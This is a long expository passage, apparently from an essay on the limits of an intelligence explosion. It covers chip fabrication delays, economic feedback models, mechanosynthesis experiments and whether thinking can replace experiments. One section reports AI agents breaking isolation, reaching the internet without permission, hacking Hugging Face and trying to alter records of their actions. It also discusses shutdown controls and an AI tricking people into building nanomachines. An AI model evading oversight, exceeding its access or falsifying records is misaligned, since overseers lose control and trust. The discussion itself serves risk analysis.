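Here *c* is the size of the computer science community, both human and artificial, measured relative to today's human community. *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys, and *R* is yearly spending on artificial scientists. If *R* is 1, a year's budget at starting prices buys as much scientific capacity as the whole human community has. Solomonoff set *A* so that the human community alone would double *x* every four years. More scientists make computers cheaper, and cheaper computers let the same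 budget buy more scientists. In this model, the community becomes infinite after about 4.6 years if *R* is 1, 11 years if it is 0.1, and 21.5 years if it is 0.01. Spending a hundredth as much therefore delays that point by only about 17 years.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware with a brain's computing power cost $10 million in 1985 and would cost $10,000 by 2025. Nvidia's B200 chip costs roughly $30,000 to $40,000 and has about 2.5 times the computing power of a brain on the middle estimate, which works out to $12,000 to $16,000 per brain. That is close to his forecast, though the estimate of the brain's computing power could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. But chips have not improved at an ever faster rate, because human engineers still direct their design.

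He did not believe in the infinity. An infinity in science, he wrote, usually means that the equations no longer hold near that point. Computers had kept getting cheaper only because engineers invented radically new technologies, such as transistors and integrated circuits, and nobody could promise that this would continue. He still thought the community would probably grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years.

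Yudkowsky also backed away from the argument. In *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (1998), he explained that he had meant it to illustrate positive feedback, and that it "does not describe a plausible situation". He saw no justification for an endless series of doublings. The scenario also left out nanotechnology and any gain in the quality of thought, which he thought made it too pessimistic. He relied on Drexler for the claim that fast manufacturing was possible.

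A later essay by Yudkowsky, *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), compares human engineers who use computers with engineers who are programs running on them. He guessed that if Intel's engineers had only ten-year-old computers, each doubling of chip speed would take about 19 months instead of the usual 18, and that with computers from ten years in the future it would take about 17. A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on such old machines, and Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many of them together. If the engineers were programs, chips six doublings ahead would make them work 64 times as fast. A problem that took them ten years of their own time would then take only about two months in the outside world.

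This result depends on the essay's explicit assumption that the engineers also have robots and sensors that speed up along with their chips. If the robots don't keep up, their speed limits the rate of progress.

### A step that thinking cannot shorten

Suppose that the first two-year cycle consists of 18 months of design and six months of fabrication, and that faster thinking shortens only the design. The *n*th doubling then takes

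0.5 + 1.5 / 2^(n − 1) years

The first three doublings take 2, 1.25 and 0.88 years, and ten doublings take eight years instead of four. After that, fabrication takes up almost all the time. It limits the chips to one doubling every six months, even if the designers think a million times faster than people.

The outcome also depends on whether new chips provide faster designers or more of them. Clock speeds have hardly risen since about 2005, and chips have improved mostly by doing more operations in parallel, so new chips may provide only more designers. In Davidson's later model of software research, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 23%. The last row of the table applies that figure to chip design.

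| Assumption | First three doublings (years) | Time for ten doublings | Fastest pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster designers, no fabrication | 2, 1, 0.5 | 4 years | No limit |
| Faster designers, six months of fabrication | 2, 1.25, 0.88 | 8 years | One doubling in six months |
| Faster designers, fabrication 10% shorter each time | 2, 1.2, 0.78 | 6.3 years | No limit |
| More designers, six months of fabrication | 2, 1.72, 1.49 | 12 years | One doubling in six months |

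Solomonoff would have disagreed with the last row. In an afterthought to his paper, he argued that a machine with the capacity of many humans would be more productive than that many separate scientists, because its parts could share every detail of their thinking.

The third row shows that a physical step prevents runaway growth only if it has a minimum length. If each cycle cut fabrication time by a tenth, all the doublings would again finish on a fixed date, after eight years. But fabrication would take less than a month by the twentieth cycle, and it is hard to see how a factory could keep getting faster. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord expects cycles to have a minimum length. If each cycle multiplied an AI's abilities by a constant factor, growth would speed up while people dropped out of the process and cycles got shorter. It would then settle into a steady exponential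 at machine speed, and flatten as the AI approached some other limit.

Steady exponential growth can still be very fast. Something that doubles every six months grows about a thousandfold in five years. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, a rate that produces a thousandfold gain in about 17 years.

The limit of one doubling in six months also assumes that each cycle starts only when the previous chips arrive. Chip companies overlap their generations, and an AI waiting for its chips could design the next generation and the one after it. Growth with a fixed delay like this can still be faster than exponential, as Ord found. But the AI would be building on untested designs. Nvidia announced the B200 and related chips in March 2024, and that summer it had to change one of the masks, the stencils that carry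 the circuit pattern, because too many of the chips were faulty. An error like this in the first of three overlapping generations could spoil all three.

### From a design to a working machine

Six months is a realistic figure for fabricating and packaging advanced chips. In 2021 the US Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that processing a wafer (the silicon disc that holds many chips) took 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced chips. Testing and packaging, which connects finished chips to memory and other components, took about six more weeks. Building new factories and power supplies takes much longer.

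| Step | Rough time | Why thinking faster helps only so much |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a new AI chip | One to three years | Thinking is most of the work, so an AI could cut this sharply |
| Making the masks | Several weeks | Machines write and inspect extremely fine patterns |
| Processing the wafers | 12 to 20 weeks | A wafer goes through over a thousand steps in order |
| Packaging and testing | About six weeks | Packaging lines are in short supply |
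| Building a chip factory | Two to four years | Construction, installing machines and tuning the process |
| Building a data centre | Four months to several years | Construction, equipment and electricity |
| Building new power lines | Four to eight years in rich countries | Permits, land and scarce equipment |

Some of these times could shrink a great deal. Google took only 15 months to design, build and install its first AI chip in the mid-2010s. AI already does some chip design, and Genewein and colleagues list improvements to the circuits of production chips among its achievements. Wafers spend much of their time waiting for the next machine, so a factory can rush an urgent batch through by making the others wait longer. The company xAI said it built its first large data centre, Colossus, in 122 days in 2024, partly by bringing in gas turbines instead of waiting for the grid.

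Other lead times have stayed long even with plenty of money. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's AI chips, began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and started mass production there in late 2024. This took three and a half years even though the factory used a process that TSMC had already mastered in Taiwan.

### Better designs, more chips or new manufacturing

*Three types of intelligence explosion* (2025), by Davidson and two colleagues at Forethought, divides the hardware loop in two. In one, AI improves chip technology, including by doing the research that chip designers, factories and machine makers do. In the other, AI and robots produce more chips. Davidson and his colleagues expect AI to automate software research first and chip production last, because building factories takes longest. They add that even if the software loop could not sustain itself, it might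 do so combined with the chip technology loop.

An existing chip factory can make a new design quickly, since it needs only new masks and a few months of processing. Nvidia's B200 does about 25 times as many FLOP/s as its V100 of 2017, a gain of about 1.6-fold a year that came partly from redesign, partly from better factories and partly from using more silicon. Redesign alone must eventually stop producing improvements, because it can only rearrange the same transistors.

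Developing a wholly new manufacturing method takes much longer. The most advanced factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). Researchers began work on it in the 1980s, the Dutch company ASML shipped its first prototype machines in 2006, and mass production started in 2019. The fastest loops, such as an AI rewriting the instructions and tools around itself, take seconds, while Ord's example of a loop that takes decades is designing a successor to EUV. Developing atomically precise manufacturing, which nanocomputers would need, is also a slow loop.

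However, predictions that an old method would soon reach its limit have often been wrong. In *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, Leitl (1996) wrote that chips were already near saturation, in reply to an email list claim that computing power doubles every two years. He expected one more jump from parallel computers, then a limit to printing circuits with light, then a wait for nanotechnology. Engineers have kept printing smaller circuits in the thirty years since. His claim that memory speed was hardly rising was more accurate, since memory is still one of the main limits on AI chips.

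Most of the recent growth in AI computing has come from buying more chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment grew about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade, while the computing that each dollar buys grew about 1.5-fold a year. Together these roughly account for the growth in computing used in the largest training runs, which has been about fourfold a year. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Capacity for running AI agents grew faster, 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips suit that work better, and Epoch AI expects that growth to slow.

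AI could pay for its own expansion. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* supposes that a chip costs about $2 an hour to run, does the work of an office worker, and earns $20 or even $200 an hour. At $20, a $35,000 chip would earn back its price in under three months, less time than it takes to process a wafer. Money would then pour into chip production, and the speed of building factories would limit growth. The calculation assumes that wages stay high, but hundreds of millions of AI workers competing for the same jobs would probably push them down. Even a much lower wage would cover the running costs, though.

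Spending cannot keep growing at its past rate for long without revenue on this scale. *Fortune* reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend a combined total of up to about $740 billion that year, mainly on data centres. If that total grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about $29 trillion in 2030, close to the annual output of the American economy. Cunningham and colleagues list capital, electricity and the growth of the wider economy among the things that may come to limit computing.

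Electricity is probably the nearest of these limits. The International Energy Agency expects data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, roughly twice as much as in 2025, and attributes three quarters of the increase to AI, according to a November 2026 report by the news site Asianet Newsable. AI's share of the increase is about 44 gigawatts of continuous power. If all of it powered chips as efficient as the B200, they would supply the computing power of about 110 million brains on the middle estimate. If efficiency kept improving as it did between the V100 and the B200, the figure would be about 500 million. The agency also reports delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment, and expects that companies will not build all the data centres they have planned.

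### Automating hardware and software research together

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these loops in an economic model. Research in one field makes research in other fields more productive. Better chips, for example, run more AI researchers, who then improve both chips and software. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the two kinds of loop together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

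A simplified case with only two fields shows how the loops add up. Suppose that the amount of AI research depends on the quality of the software multiplied by the quality of the hardware. Each field has its own returns to research, *r*. If total research grows by 1%, software then improves by about *r*(software) per cent and hardware by about *r*(hardware) per cent. The AI workforce grows by the sum of the two. Progress therefore accelerates if

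r(software) + r(hardware) > 1

If software research has returns of 0.7, software self-improvement slows down on fixed hardware. Adding hardware research with returns of even 0.4 brings the sum to 1.1, which is above 1, so the combined self-improvement speeds up.

The history of chip research suggests returns far above 0.4. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. So the number of researchers doubled a little over four times while density doubled about twenty times, which gives returns of about 5. This figure is too high, because chipmakers also spent more and more on factories and machines, and researchers alone could not have achieved the increase in density. But it suggests that a shortage of ideas is a smaller obstacle for hardware than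 the time it takes to build factories that use them.

In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other fields leads to infinite growth within six years. They also find that tasks AI cannot yet do would not prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. Chan and colleagues say that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would limit progress.

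The six-year figure is weaker evidence than the condition for acceleration. Ord argues that economic models of this type treat feedback as continuous and so ignore the time each round takes. Six years allows about two rounds of factory building at three years each. Growth that fast would have to come from better software and new chip designs made in existing factories, and both would slow if they needed more chips than those factories could produce.

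### Who lets the machine have the hardware?

An AI has only the hardware that people let it use, unless it takes more by force or fraud. The owner of a data centre can switch it off, a chipmaker can refuse to sell, and a government can forbid the sale. People make these decisions at human speed, so even an AI that thought a million times faster would have to wait for them, though it might be able to persuade them.

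In 2026 both companies and governments used this power. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In its November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company said that its frontier model training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. According to the legal publication *Lawfare*, the US Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Taking a model off the market reduces a company's income and the number of people who use the model, but does not by itself stop the company from using it for its own research.

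AI systems can also get around such controls. Chan and colleagues describe how about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, coordinated through a makeshift message board. They got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of what they had done. Stealing enough hardware to train a better successor would be much harder to hide. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy 10,000 B200 chips for about 46 days at full speed, and the chips alone would draw about ten megawatts.

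Companies have strong reasons not to pause for long. Chan and colleagues expect automated research to give a major competitive edge, and they note that AI companies are investing a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. If one state seemed about to turn a small lead into a decisive one, its rivals might threaten or attack it first. A pause also gives up more progress when research is faster. If automated research were ten times as fast as today's, an 11-day pause like OpenAI's would give up almost four months of progress at today's pace, and a competitor that kept going could gain that much ground.

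Binding rules for every developer would reduce this pressure. Ord mentions limits on how much AI capabilities may grow in a month, and compulsory pauses when they reach certain levels. The news site Transformer reported in December 2026 that the draft SAFE AI Act, a bill before the US Congress, would let the government require limits on the growth of capabilities. The bill has not become law, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

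The chip supply chain would make such limits easier to enforce than limits on software. ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines, and it sold 44 in 2024. A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and a data centre that uses a gigawatt is hard to conceal. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, although it has changed the rules several times. Controls on new machines and chips can slow the growth of computing power over years, but they don't affect chips already installed, which are all a software-only acceleration would need.

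## What would it take to build the first nanocomputer?

A nanocomputer needs parts in which almost every atom is in a chosen place. The best tool for making such parts would be a machine that already has them, but none exists, so somebody has to build the first one with cruder tools. Until then, an AI can't use the calculated gains, such as rod logic performing several thousand times as many FLOP per joule as Nvidia's B200 chip.

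Chemists can already make vast numbers of molecules with the same atoms in the same arrangement. But these molecules usually have tens or hundreds of atoms, while a nanocomputer would have billions. Researchers have proposed two ways to build such large structures with the same precision. One is mechanosynthesis, which uses the probe of a microscope to press small molecules together at chosen points. The other is to design proteins and DNA strands that assemble themselves into soft machines, then use those machines to build others from harder materials.

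### Building with a probe

A scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp needle over a surface at a distance of less than a nanometre. A small voltage makes electrons jump the gap, and the resulting current falls about tenfold for every extra tenth of a nanometre, so it shows the height of individual atoms. The needle can also move them. In 1989 Don Eigler's team at IBM spelled the company's name with 35 xenon atoms, which took about 22 hours. Xenon atoms barely stick to a surface, so the letters lasted only while the metal was extremely cold. Later experiments changed the stronger bonds inside molecules. Scientific American describes how an IBM team used a probe to make triangulene, a triangle of six carbon rings that is too reactive for chemists to make in the usual way.

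A machine would need strong bonds between its parts, formed at exact positions. The microscope's needle is a poor tool for this because it ends in a clump of metal whose atoms are not precisely arranged. CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, reverses the setup. Identical molecules standing on a flat surface act as the needles, and the object under construction moves. Ordinary chemistry produces these molecules, so each is atomically exact. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025) introduced them. Somewhereville's *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2026) shows one of them pulling a single hydrogen atom from a chosen site.

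The next task was to add atoms. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used a six-step procedure to place carbon atoms two at a time, at 4 degrees above absolute zero. Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas, who helped design link logic, are among the co-authors.

1. Chemists make a tool molecule. It is a rigid cage on three legs, with a pair of carbon atoms on top and an iodine atom as a protective cap.
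2. The researchers scatter these molecules over flat silicon, where some of them stand upright. Above them they hold a small silicon chip whose surface is covered in hydrogen.
3. They remove two hydrogen atoms from the spot on the chip where they want the carbon.
4. A voltage pulse knocks the iodine off one tool, which exposes a reactive carbon atom.
5. They switch off the voltage and bring the chip towards the tool, 0.05 nanometres closer on each attempt, until the carbon bonds to the silicon.
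6. They pull the chip away. The bond between the carbon pair and the cage breaks, and the pair stays on the chip.

This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. Cowie and colleagues repeated it to draw an X from nine pairs of atoms. They also added a second pair to one already on the chip, making a four-carbon chain, and built two such chains side by side in four steps. Those steps had success rates of 93%, 97%, 92% and 84%, so the whole sequence would succeed about 70% of the time.

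The results depend heavily on the tool and the surface. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same tool on silicon without hydrogen. It left a carbon pair behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and in many of the others it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. They then replaced one germanium atom in the cage with carbon, which strengthened the bond that had been breaking. The new tool removed a silicon atom every time, in 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and 100 at 77 kelvin, roughly the temperature of liquid nitrogen. They used it to cut an L-shape about ten atoms in size, and could remove stray atoms from the surface in the same way. With only 163 attempts, though, the true failure rate could still be nearly 2%.

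These patterns are far simpler than a computer. Merkle and colleagues' model of part of one link-logic gate has 120,695 atoms, more than 6,000 times as many as the X. The calculations behind the experiments couldn't reliably predict which of two bonds would break when the tool pulled away, so the researchers had to test it. The bonds' calculated strengths were within about 1% of each other.

### One atom a second

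A probe that placed one atom a second, without pauses or errors, would take about 32 years to place a billion atoms, enough for a diamond cube about 180 nanometres wide. Drexler's rod-logic computer would fill a cube 400 nanometres wide. If that cube were solid diamond, it would contain about 11 billion atoms, and the same probe would need about 360 years to build it. Matching one brain would take about a million such computers, on the middle estimate.

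The real experiments are even slower because the researchers scan the surface after each approach. If each transfer of a carbon pair took ten minutes, placing a billion atoms would take about 9,500 years.

More probes would help, but a million of them cannot work on the same speck at once. If each built a whole device, the first million devices would all be ready at the same time, after 32 years. Or a thousand probes could each build a million-atom part in about 12 days, and other tools would then have to join the parts.

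Faster probes would help more. Drexler has argued that a moving part a million times smaller can repeat its motion a million times as often, and that molecular tools could perform around a million reactions a second. At that speed, one tool would place a billion atoms in about 17 minutes.

A machine that copies itself would add a second kind of speed-up. Project Syndicate's *It's a Smaller World* notes that if the number of machines doubles every generation, one machine becomes more than a million after 20 generations, and that bacteria already multiply this way. The table is based on a billion atoms for each device or self-copying machine.

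| Method | Time for the first device | Time for a million devices |
|---|---|---|
| One probe, one atom a second | 32 years | 32 million years |
| A million probes, one atom a second each | 32 years | 32 years |
| Self-copying machine, one atom a second | 32 years | About 630 years |
| Self-copying machine, a million atoms a second | 17 minutes | Under 6 hours |

Self-copying is therefore useless at the speed of today's probes but extremely powerful at the speed Drexler expects. The last row also omits the time needed to build the first such machine, which nobody has designed in full detail.

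Errors are as serious an obstacle as speed. If each step succeeds 97% of the time, the chance of completing a thousand steps without a mistake is less than one in a trillion. Even with one error per billion atoms, a billion-atom device would be perfect only 37% of the time. Builders would have to find and repair mistakes as they went, or design machines that still work with some atoms out of place.

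### Parts that assemble themselves

Proteins and DNA assemble without a probe, because random motion brings their parts together and the parts stick where they fit. Trillions of copies can form at once in a small tube. In the exchange with Smalley described below, Drexler outlined a route that starts from this self-assembly.

1. Researchers use self-assembly to build simple molecular machines that work in water.
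2. These machines hold reactive molecules in position and so give the researchers some control over where reactions happen.
3. The researchers use that control to build stiffer machines, which position molecules more precisely.
4. They repeat this until the machines can build hard materials, and other machines, without water.

Researchers have made the most progress on the first step. In 2006 Paul Rothemund of Caltech folded a virus's DNA strand, about 7,000 units long, into stars and smiling faces about 100 nanometres across, using more than 200 short strands to hold each shape together. Researchers have also made some progress towards the second step. In 2016 Jonas Funke and Hendrik Dietz in Munich used a DNA hinge to adjust the average distance between two molecules in steps of 0.04 nanometres. Two years later, another Munich group built a DNA arm that electric fields could swing around.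 Nobody has used such an arm to build a stiffer one.

The second step is difficult with soft parts, because heat makes them jitter more than stiff ones. Holding a molecule at room temperature to within 0.05 nanometres of its target, a third of the length of a bond in diamond, would take a stiffness of about 1.7 newtons per metre. An arm a hundred times softer would jitter ten times as much, about half a nanometre, and could bring the molecule into contact with several wrong atoms. Funke and Dietz could set the average distance finely, but the molecules still move around that average.

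Yudkowsky and Soares think nature is evidence that the route is possible. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, points out that algae are solar-powered factories a few thousandths of a millimetre wide that can copy themselves in less than a day. Their ribosomes assemble almost any protein from coded instructions. Proteins are weak because the forces holding their folds in place are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. But some proteins help to make much harder materials, such as bone and the lignin in wood. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that evolution kept to soft proteins because small mutations can improve them, and that a designer would not have this restriction.

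These examples show that molecular machines can copy themselves and make hard materials. They are weaker evidence for nanocomputers, because bone and wood are not atomically exact, and no organism builds anything like a rod-logic gate. An algal cell also inherits working molecular machinery from its parent, so it never has to build the first machines.

### An AI with one pair of hands

The scenario in which an AI orders proteins by email dates from Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008). The AI needs almost no human help, because it only has to find one person, paid or tricked, to mix the proteins that laboratories send. In water, the mixture forms a primitive machine that accepts instructions, perhaps as sound, and builds a better machine, which then builds a better one still.

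Yudkowsky imagined that this might take about a week from the moment the AI solved the protein-folding problem. An AI that thought a million times as fast as a person would have about 19,000 years of thinking time in that week. He stressed that this was only the plan he could come up with, and that a more intelligent mind might find a faster one.

AlphaFold met one of the scenario's premises in 2020, when it predicted the shapes of many proteins from their sequences about as accurately as laboratory measurements could. Custom DNA and proteins were already on sale in 2008. But Yudkowsky's AI would also have to work in reverse, starting from a job and finding a set of sequences that will do it together, in a mixture where each protein affects the others. Researchers can now design proteins that stick to chosen targets, which is much simpler than building something on command. Nobody has made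 a protein system that takes outside instructions and assembles whatever they specify, or used one to make a harder machine.

The number of attempts needed matters more than how fast the AI thinks. With three-day deliveries, ten generations of machines would take a month if each worked the first time, and 300 days if each needed ten attempts in sequence. An AI could reduce the number of rounds by ordering many variants at once, but it could not test a second-generation machine until the first generation worked. The forum post *Contra EY* argues that an AI would rely on "imperfect human hands" for all its physical research until it had its own nanomachines. On Yudkowsky's view, that period could be very short.

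### Drexler against Smalley

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, a family of carbon molecules. In a 2001 article, Smalley argued that a machine could not build things atom by atom because it would have to control not only the atom it was placing but all the atoms around the reaction. It would need many "fingers", which would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to release the atoms they held.

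*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains their exchange of letters. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. His machines would position reactive molecules, whose atoms stay attached to their neighbours during the reaction, much as enzymes and ribosomes do. In another letter, on the website of the Foresight Institute, which he co-founded, he pointed out that Smalley had predicted in 1999 that people would learn to build things one atom at a time.

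Smalley then asked what would take the place of enzymes. Enzymes and ribosomes work in water, and biology cannot make a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. If Drexler's machines worked without water, they would need a kind of chemistry nobody had discovered. Drexler answered that his machines would resemble a factory, with conveyors and positioning devices, and that exact positioning would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but usually not the intended one. He expected the list of reactions that worked reliably to be very short.

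The experiments of 2026 count against Smalley's strongest claim. CBN's tools form and break strong bonds at chosen sites in a vacuum, without water or fingers. On bare silicon, however, pushing produced the wrong result almost half the time, much as Smalley predicted. Changing one atom of the tool or preparing the surface, the remedy Drexler had proposed, made the outcome far more reliable.

Smalley was right about other things. The list of dependable reactions is still short, mainly removing hydrogen, removing silicon, and adding a carbon pair to silicon or to another carbon pair. He also said the tool would need a structure around the reacting atoms to hold them in the right position, and CBN's cage and legs do that. The reactions happen only at very low temperatures, and nobody has come close to a million reactions a second.

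### The 2006 verdict

*Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a National Research Council report requested by the US Congress, concluded that self-assembly could make materials and devices of moderate complexity at the molecular scale. The parts of a bacterial ribosome, including about 55 proteins, will assemble themselves in a test tube. But simple self-assembly has no way to correct mistakes, so the chance of a fatal mistake rises with the number of parts. If each part had a 99.9% chance of joining correctly, an object with 55 parts would come out right 95% of the time, and one with 10,000 parts about once in 22,000 attempts. Cells avoid this problem by sorting and checking parts at each stage.

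The committee was more doubtful about factories that would build large objects atom by atom. It found Drexler's calculations hard to evaluate because nobody had demonstrated many of the key steps. It wrote that strong three-dimensional structures might be easy to build, but only with "tools that do not yet exist". It concluded that nobody could reliably predict which reactions such factories could perform, how often they would make mistakes, how fast they would run or how much energy they would waste. It recommended funding experiments to test the theory.

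Twenty years later, researchers have some of those tools and have measured the error rates of a few reactions. They still have no figures for speed or energy use in anything like a factory, and the estimates for rod logic and link logic depend on both kinds of progress.

The committee also considered starting from ordinary chip factories, which at the time made wires 90 nanometres wide. If the width kept halving every five years, wires would reach the scale of atoms in about 40 years, or around 2046. At that pace, wires would be about 6 nanometres wide by 2026, but the narrowest in production are roughly twice that. The committee warned that silicon transistors would stop working before they reached atomic size, so chipmakers might lose their reason to continue.

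### Is diamond a dead end?

Diamond is very stiff, so it is an obvious material for tiny machines. In 2008 Freitas and Merkle described nine molecular tools for building it, based on quantum-mechanical simulations of 65 reaction sequences, but nobody has yet built diamond with these tools. Freitas and Merkle belonged to the Nanofactory Collaboration, which planned to start with single reactions on diamond, go on to larger structures, then run many tools in parallel, and finally build a factory that could copy itself.

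A computational physicist who writes as titotal reviewed this work in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), after Yudkowsky began using the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" for machines that a hostile AI might build. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, helped with the review. His group had tried to test the diamond plan in the laboratory, but diamond surfaces proved so hard to work with that the group switched to silicon. titotal called the field "fairly dead" and doubted that an AI could revive it quickly.

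One reader of *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* objected that at least two private companies were still working on mechanosynthesis, and CBN's results since then show that research had not stopped. Another noted that Drexler had deliberately chosen diamond as a hard test case, so failure with diamond is weak evidence about other materials. The 2025 and 2026 work, which used silicon, supports this point. But there is no full set of tools for building machines out of silicon and carbon either, even in simulation.

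A third group replied that Yudkowsky's argument never depended on diamond, because an AI that failed with one technology would try another. Some suggested engineered microbes as an alternative. Others answered that people should lower their confidence at least a little when the example they have cited for years turns out to be much harder than they thought. titotal said the review had examined only one proposed method and agreed that it did not refute the wider case for AI risk.

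This last dispute is mostly about whether an AI could be dangerous, and an engineered microbe might be enough to make it so. But a microbe would not give an AI more computing power. That requires machines that are fast, hard and exact, and replacing diamond with a softer material would also lower their performance.

### Does an AI need nanocomputers?

One reader of titotal's review pointed out a second circular problem, that an AI might need far more computing power to invent nanotechnology and might need nanotechnology to get that power. This would be a serious obstacle if conventional chips were too weak, but they probably aren't, since a large data centre can already match the computing power of millions of brains on the middle estimate. If software can turn that computing power into superhuman research, the AI could then work on nanocomputers using the chips it already has.

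An AI also wouldn't need tiny machines to gain power over people. The forum post *For FAI* argues that an AI somewhat more capable than human leaders could manipulate institutions, make allies and outplan its opponents, and that talk of nanotechnology only makes the danger sound less credible. This argument is about power and doesn't show how intelligent the AI could become.

Robots could also reduce an AI's dependence on people. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that physical production will grow in three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robots replace them in factories, and nanotechnology comes last. The robots could also run laboratories, including the microscopes that mechanosynthesis needs. Such work might improve the tools it uses. For example, a Department of Energy project aims to use a fixed molecular tool to pull defective atoms off a microscope's tip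 until the tip is atomically sharp, which would allow more precise work.

If nanocomputers come last, they can't start an intelligence explosion, but they could extend one that had run short of electricity. By the straight-line estimate for language models, switching to rod logic would add the equivalent of about two and a half years of progress at the recent rate, but only after somebody had built enough of the machines to fill a data centre.

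## How far can thinking replace experiments and human hands?

Better chips and the first nanocomputer both depend on experiments. The delay to an AI would depend on how many of them it could replace with thinking, and estimates range from nearly all to hardly any.

### Two views from 2008

Yudkowsky argued in the short story *That Alien Message* (2008) that a fast enough mind needs very little data. In the story, stars change brightness one at a time, and over seven weeks the changes encode a picture of about four million bits. The people of Earth, who have an average IQ of 140, study it for the ten years before the next one arrives. From a few pictures they work out much of the physics of the senders' world. The senders are slow and not very bright. Over half a billion years, or three days for the senders, the humans get onto the senders' computer network and build nanomachines in their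 world, much as in Yudkowsky's mail-order protein scenario.

Yudkowsky argued that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his data. He claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame, as one hypothesis among others. He accepted that data limit what anyone can deduce, since each extra bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. But he thought humans were nowhere near this limit.

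Thinking of a theory is much easier than knowing it is true. An apple that falls one metre reaches about 4.4 metres a second. At that speed, the positions predicted by Newton's theory and general relativity differ by roughly 10⁻¹⁶ metres, less than the width of a proton. One pixel of the webcam might cover a millimetre. Even with both theories on its list, the superintelligence could not tell them apart without another measurement.

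Much of the progress in Yudkowsky's story also depends on new data. After ten years of thinking about the first picture, the humans have two rival theories, and the second picture rules one out within 128 bits, or about two minutes. Later they read the senders' physics papers, so they benefit from experiments that others had to carry out.

Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, took the opposite view in The Technium's *Thinkism* (2008). "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argued that no mind could discover how cells age by reading existing research, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, since a cell's metabolism runs at its own pace. Computer models of cells can run faster, but scientists still have to check them against real cells. Kelly agreed that a superhuman AI would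 speed up science, but argued that the results would not be instant.

He went too far in claiming that without a particle collider, even physicists a thousand times smarter "will know nothing new". Existing data can contain discoveries that nobody has noticed. Astronomers knew by 1859 that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory, and Einstein explained the discrepancy 56 years later. Biologists discovered CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. An AI might therefore begin with a burst of discoveries from old data. Once it had made those discoveries, its progress would depend on new measurements.

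### The returns to intelligence

The CRISPR example comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. His position is between Yudkowsky's and Kelly's. He applies the economists' idea of marginal returns to intelligence. Just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, a laboratory that is waiting for its cells to grow gains little from more intelligence. Besides the speed of the physical world, he lists four things that can limit a very intelligent AI: missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, laws and other human constraints, and the laws of physics.

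Amodei imagines millions of AI systems, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, but he guesses that they would speed up biology only about tenfold, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He is very sceptical that they could fit a century of progress into one year, because experiments and new equipment need several rounds, each of which takes a minimum time. Over longer periods, he expects the AI systems to find ways around many of these limits, for example by replacing slow animal experiments with faster ones on cells.

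Amodei's main reason for expecting as much as a tenfold speedup is that a few discoveries, such as gene editing and better microscopes, have driven much of biology. A small number of people made these discoveries, often several each, which suggests that skill mattered more than lengthy experiments. The pattern could also mean that successful scientists get more money and better laboratories. Amodei presents the figure as a guess, and nobody has a good way to measure it.

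### One project, step by step

Amdahl's law, which limits how much extra copies of an AI can speed up a task, applies to any process with a part that can't be sped up. If that part takes a tenth of the original time, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast, however fast the rest becomes.

Suppose that a team needs five rounds of work to develop a new device, and that each round takes 100 days. The total time is

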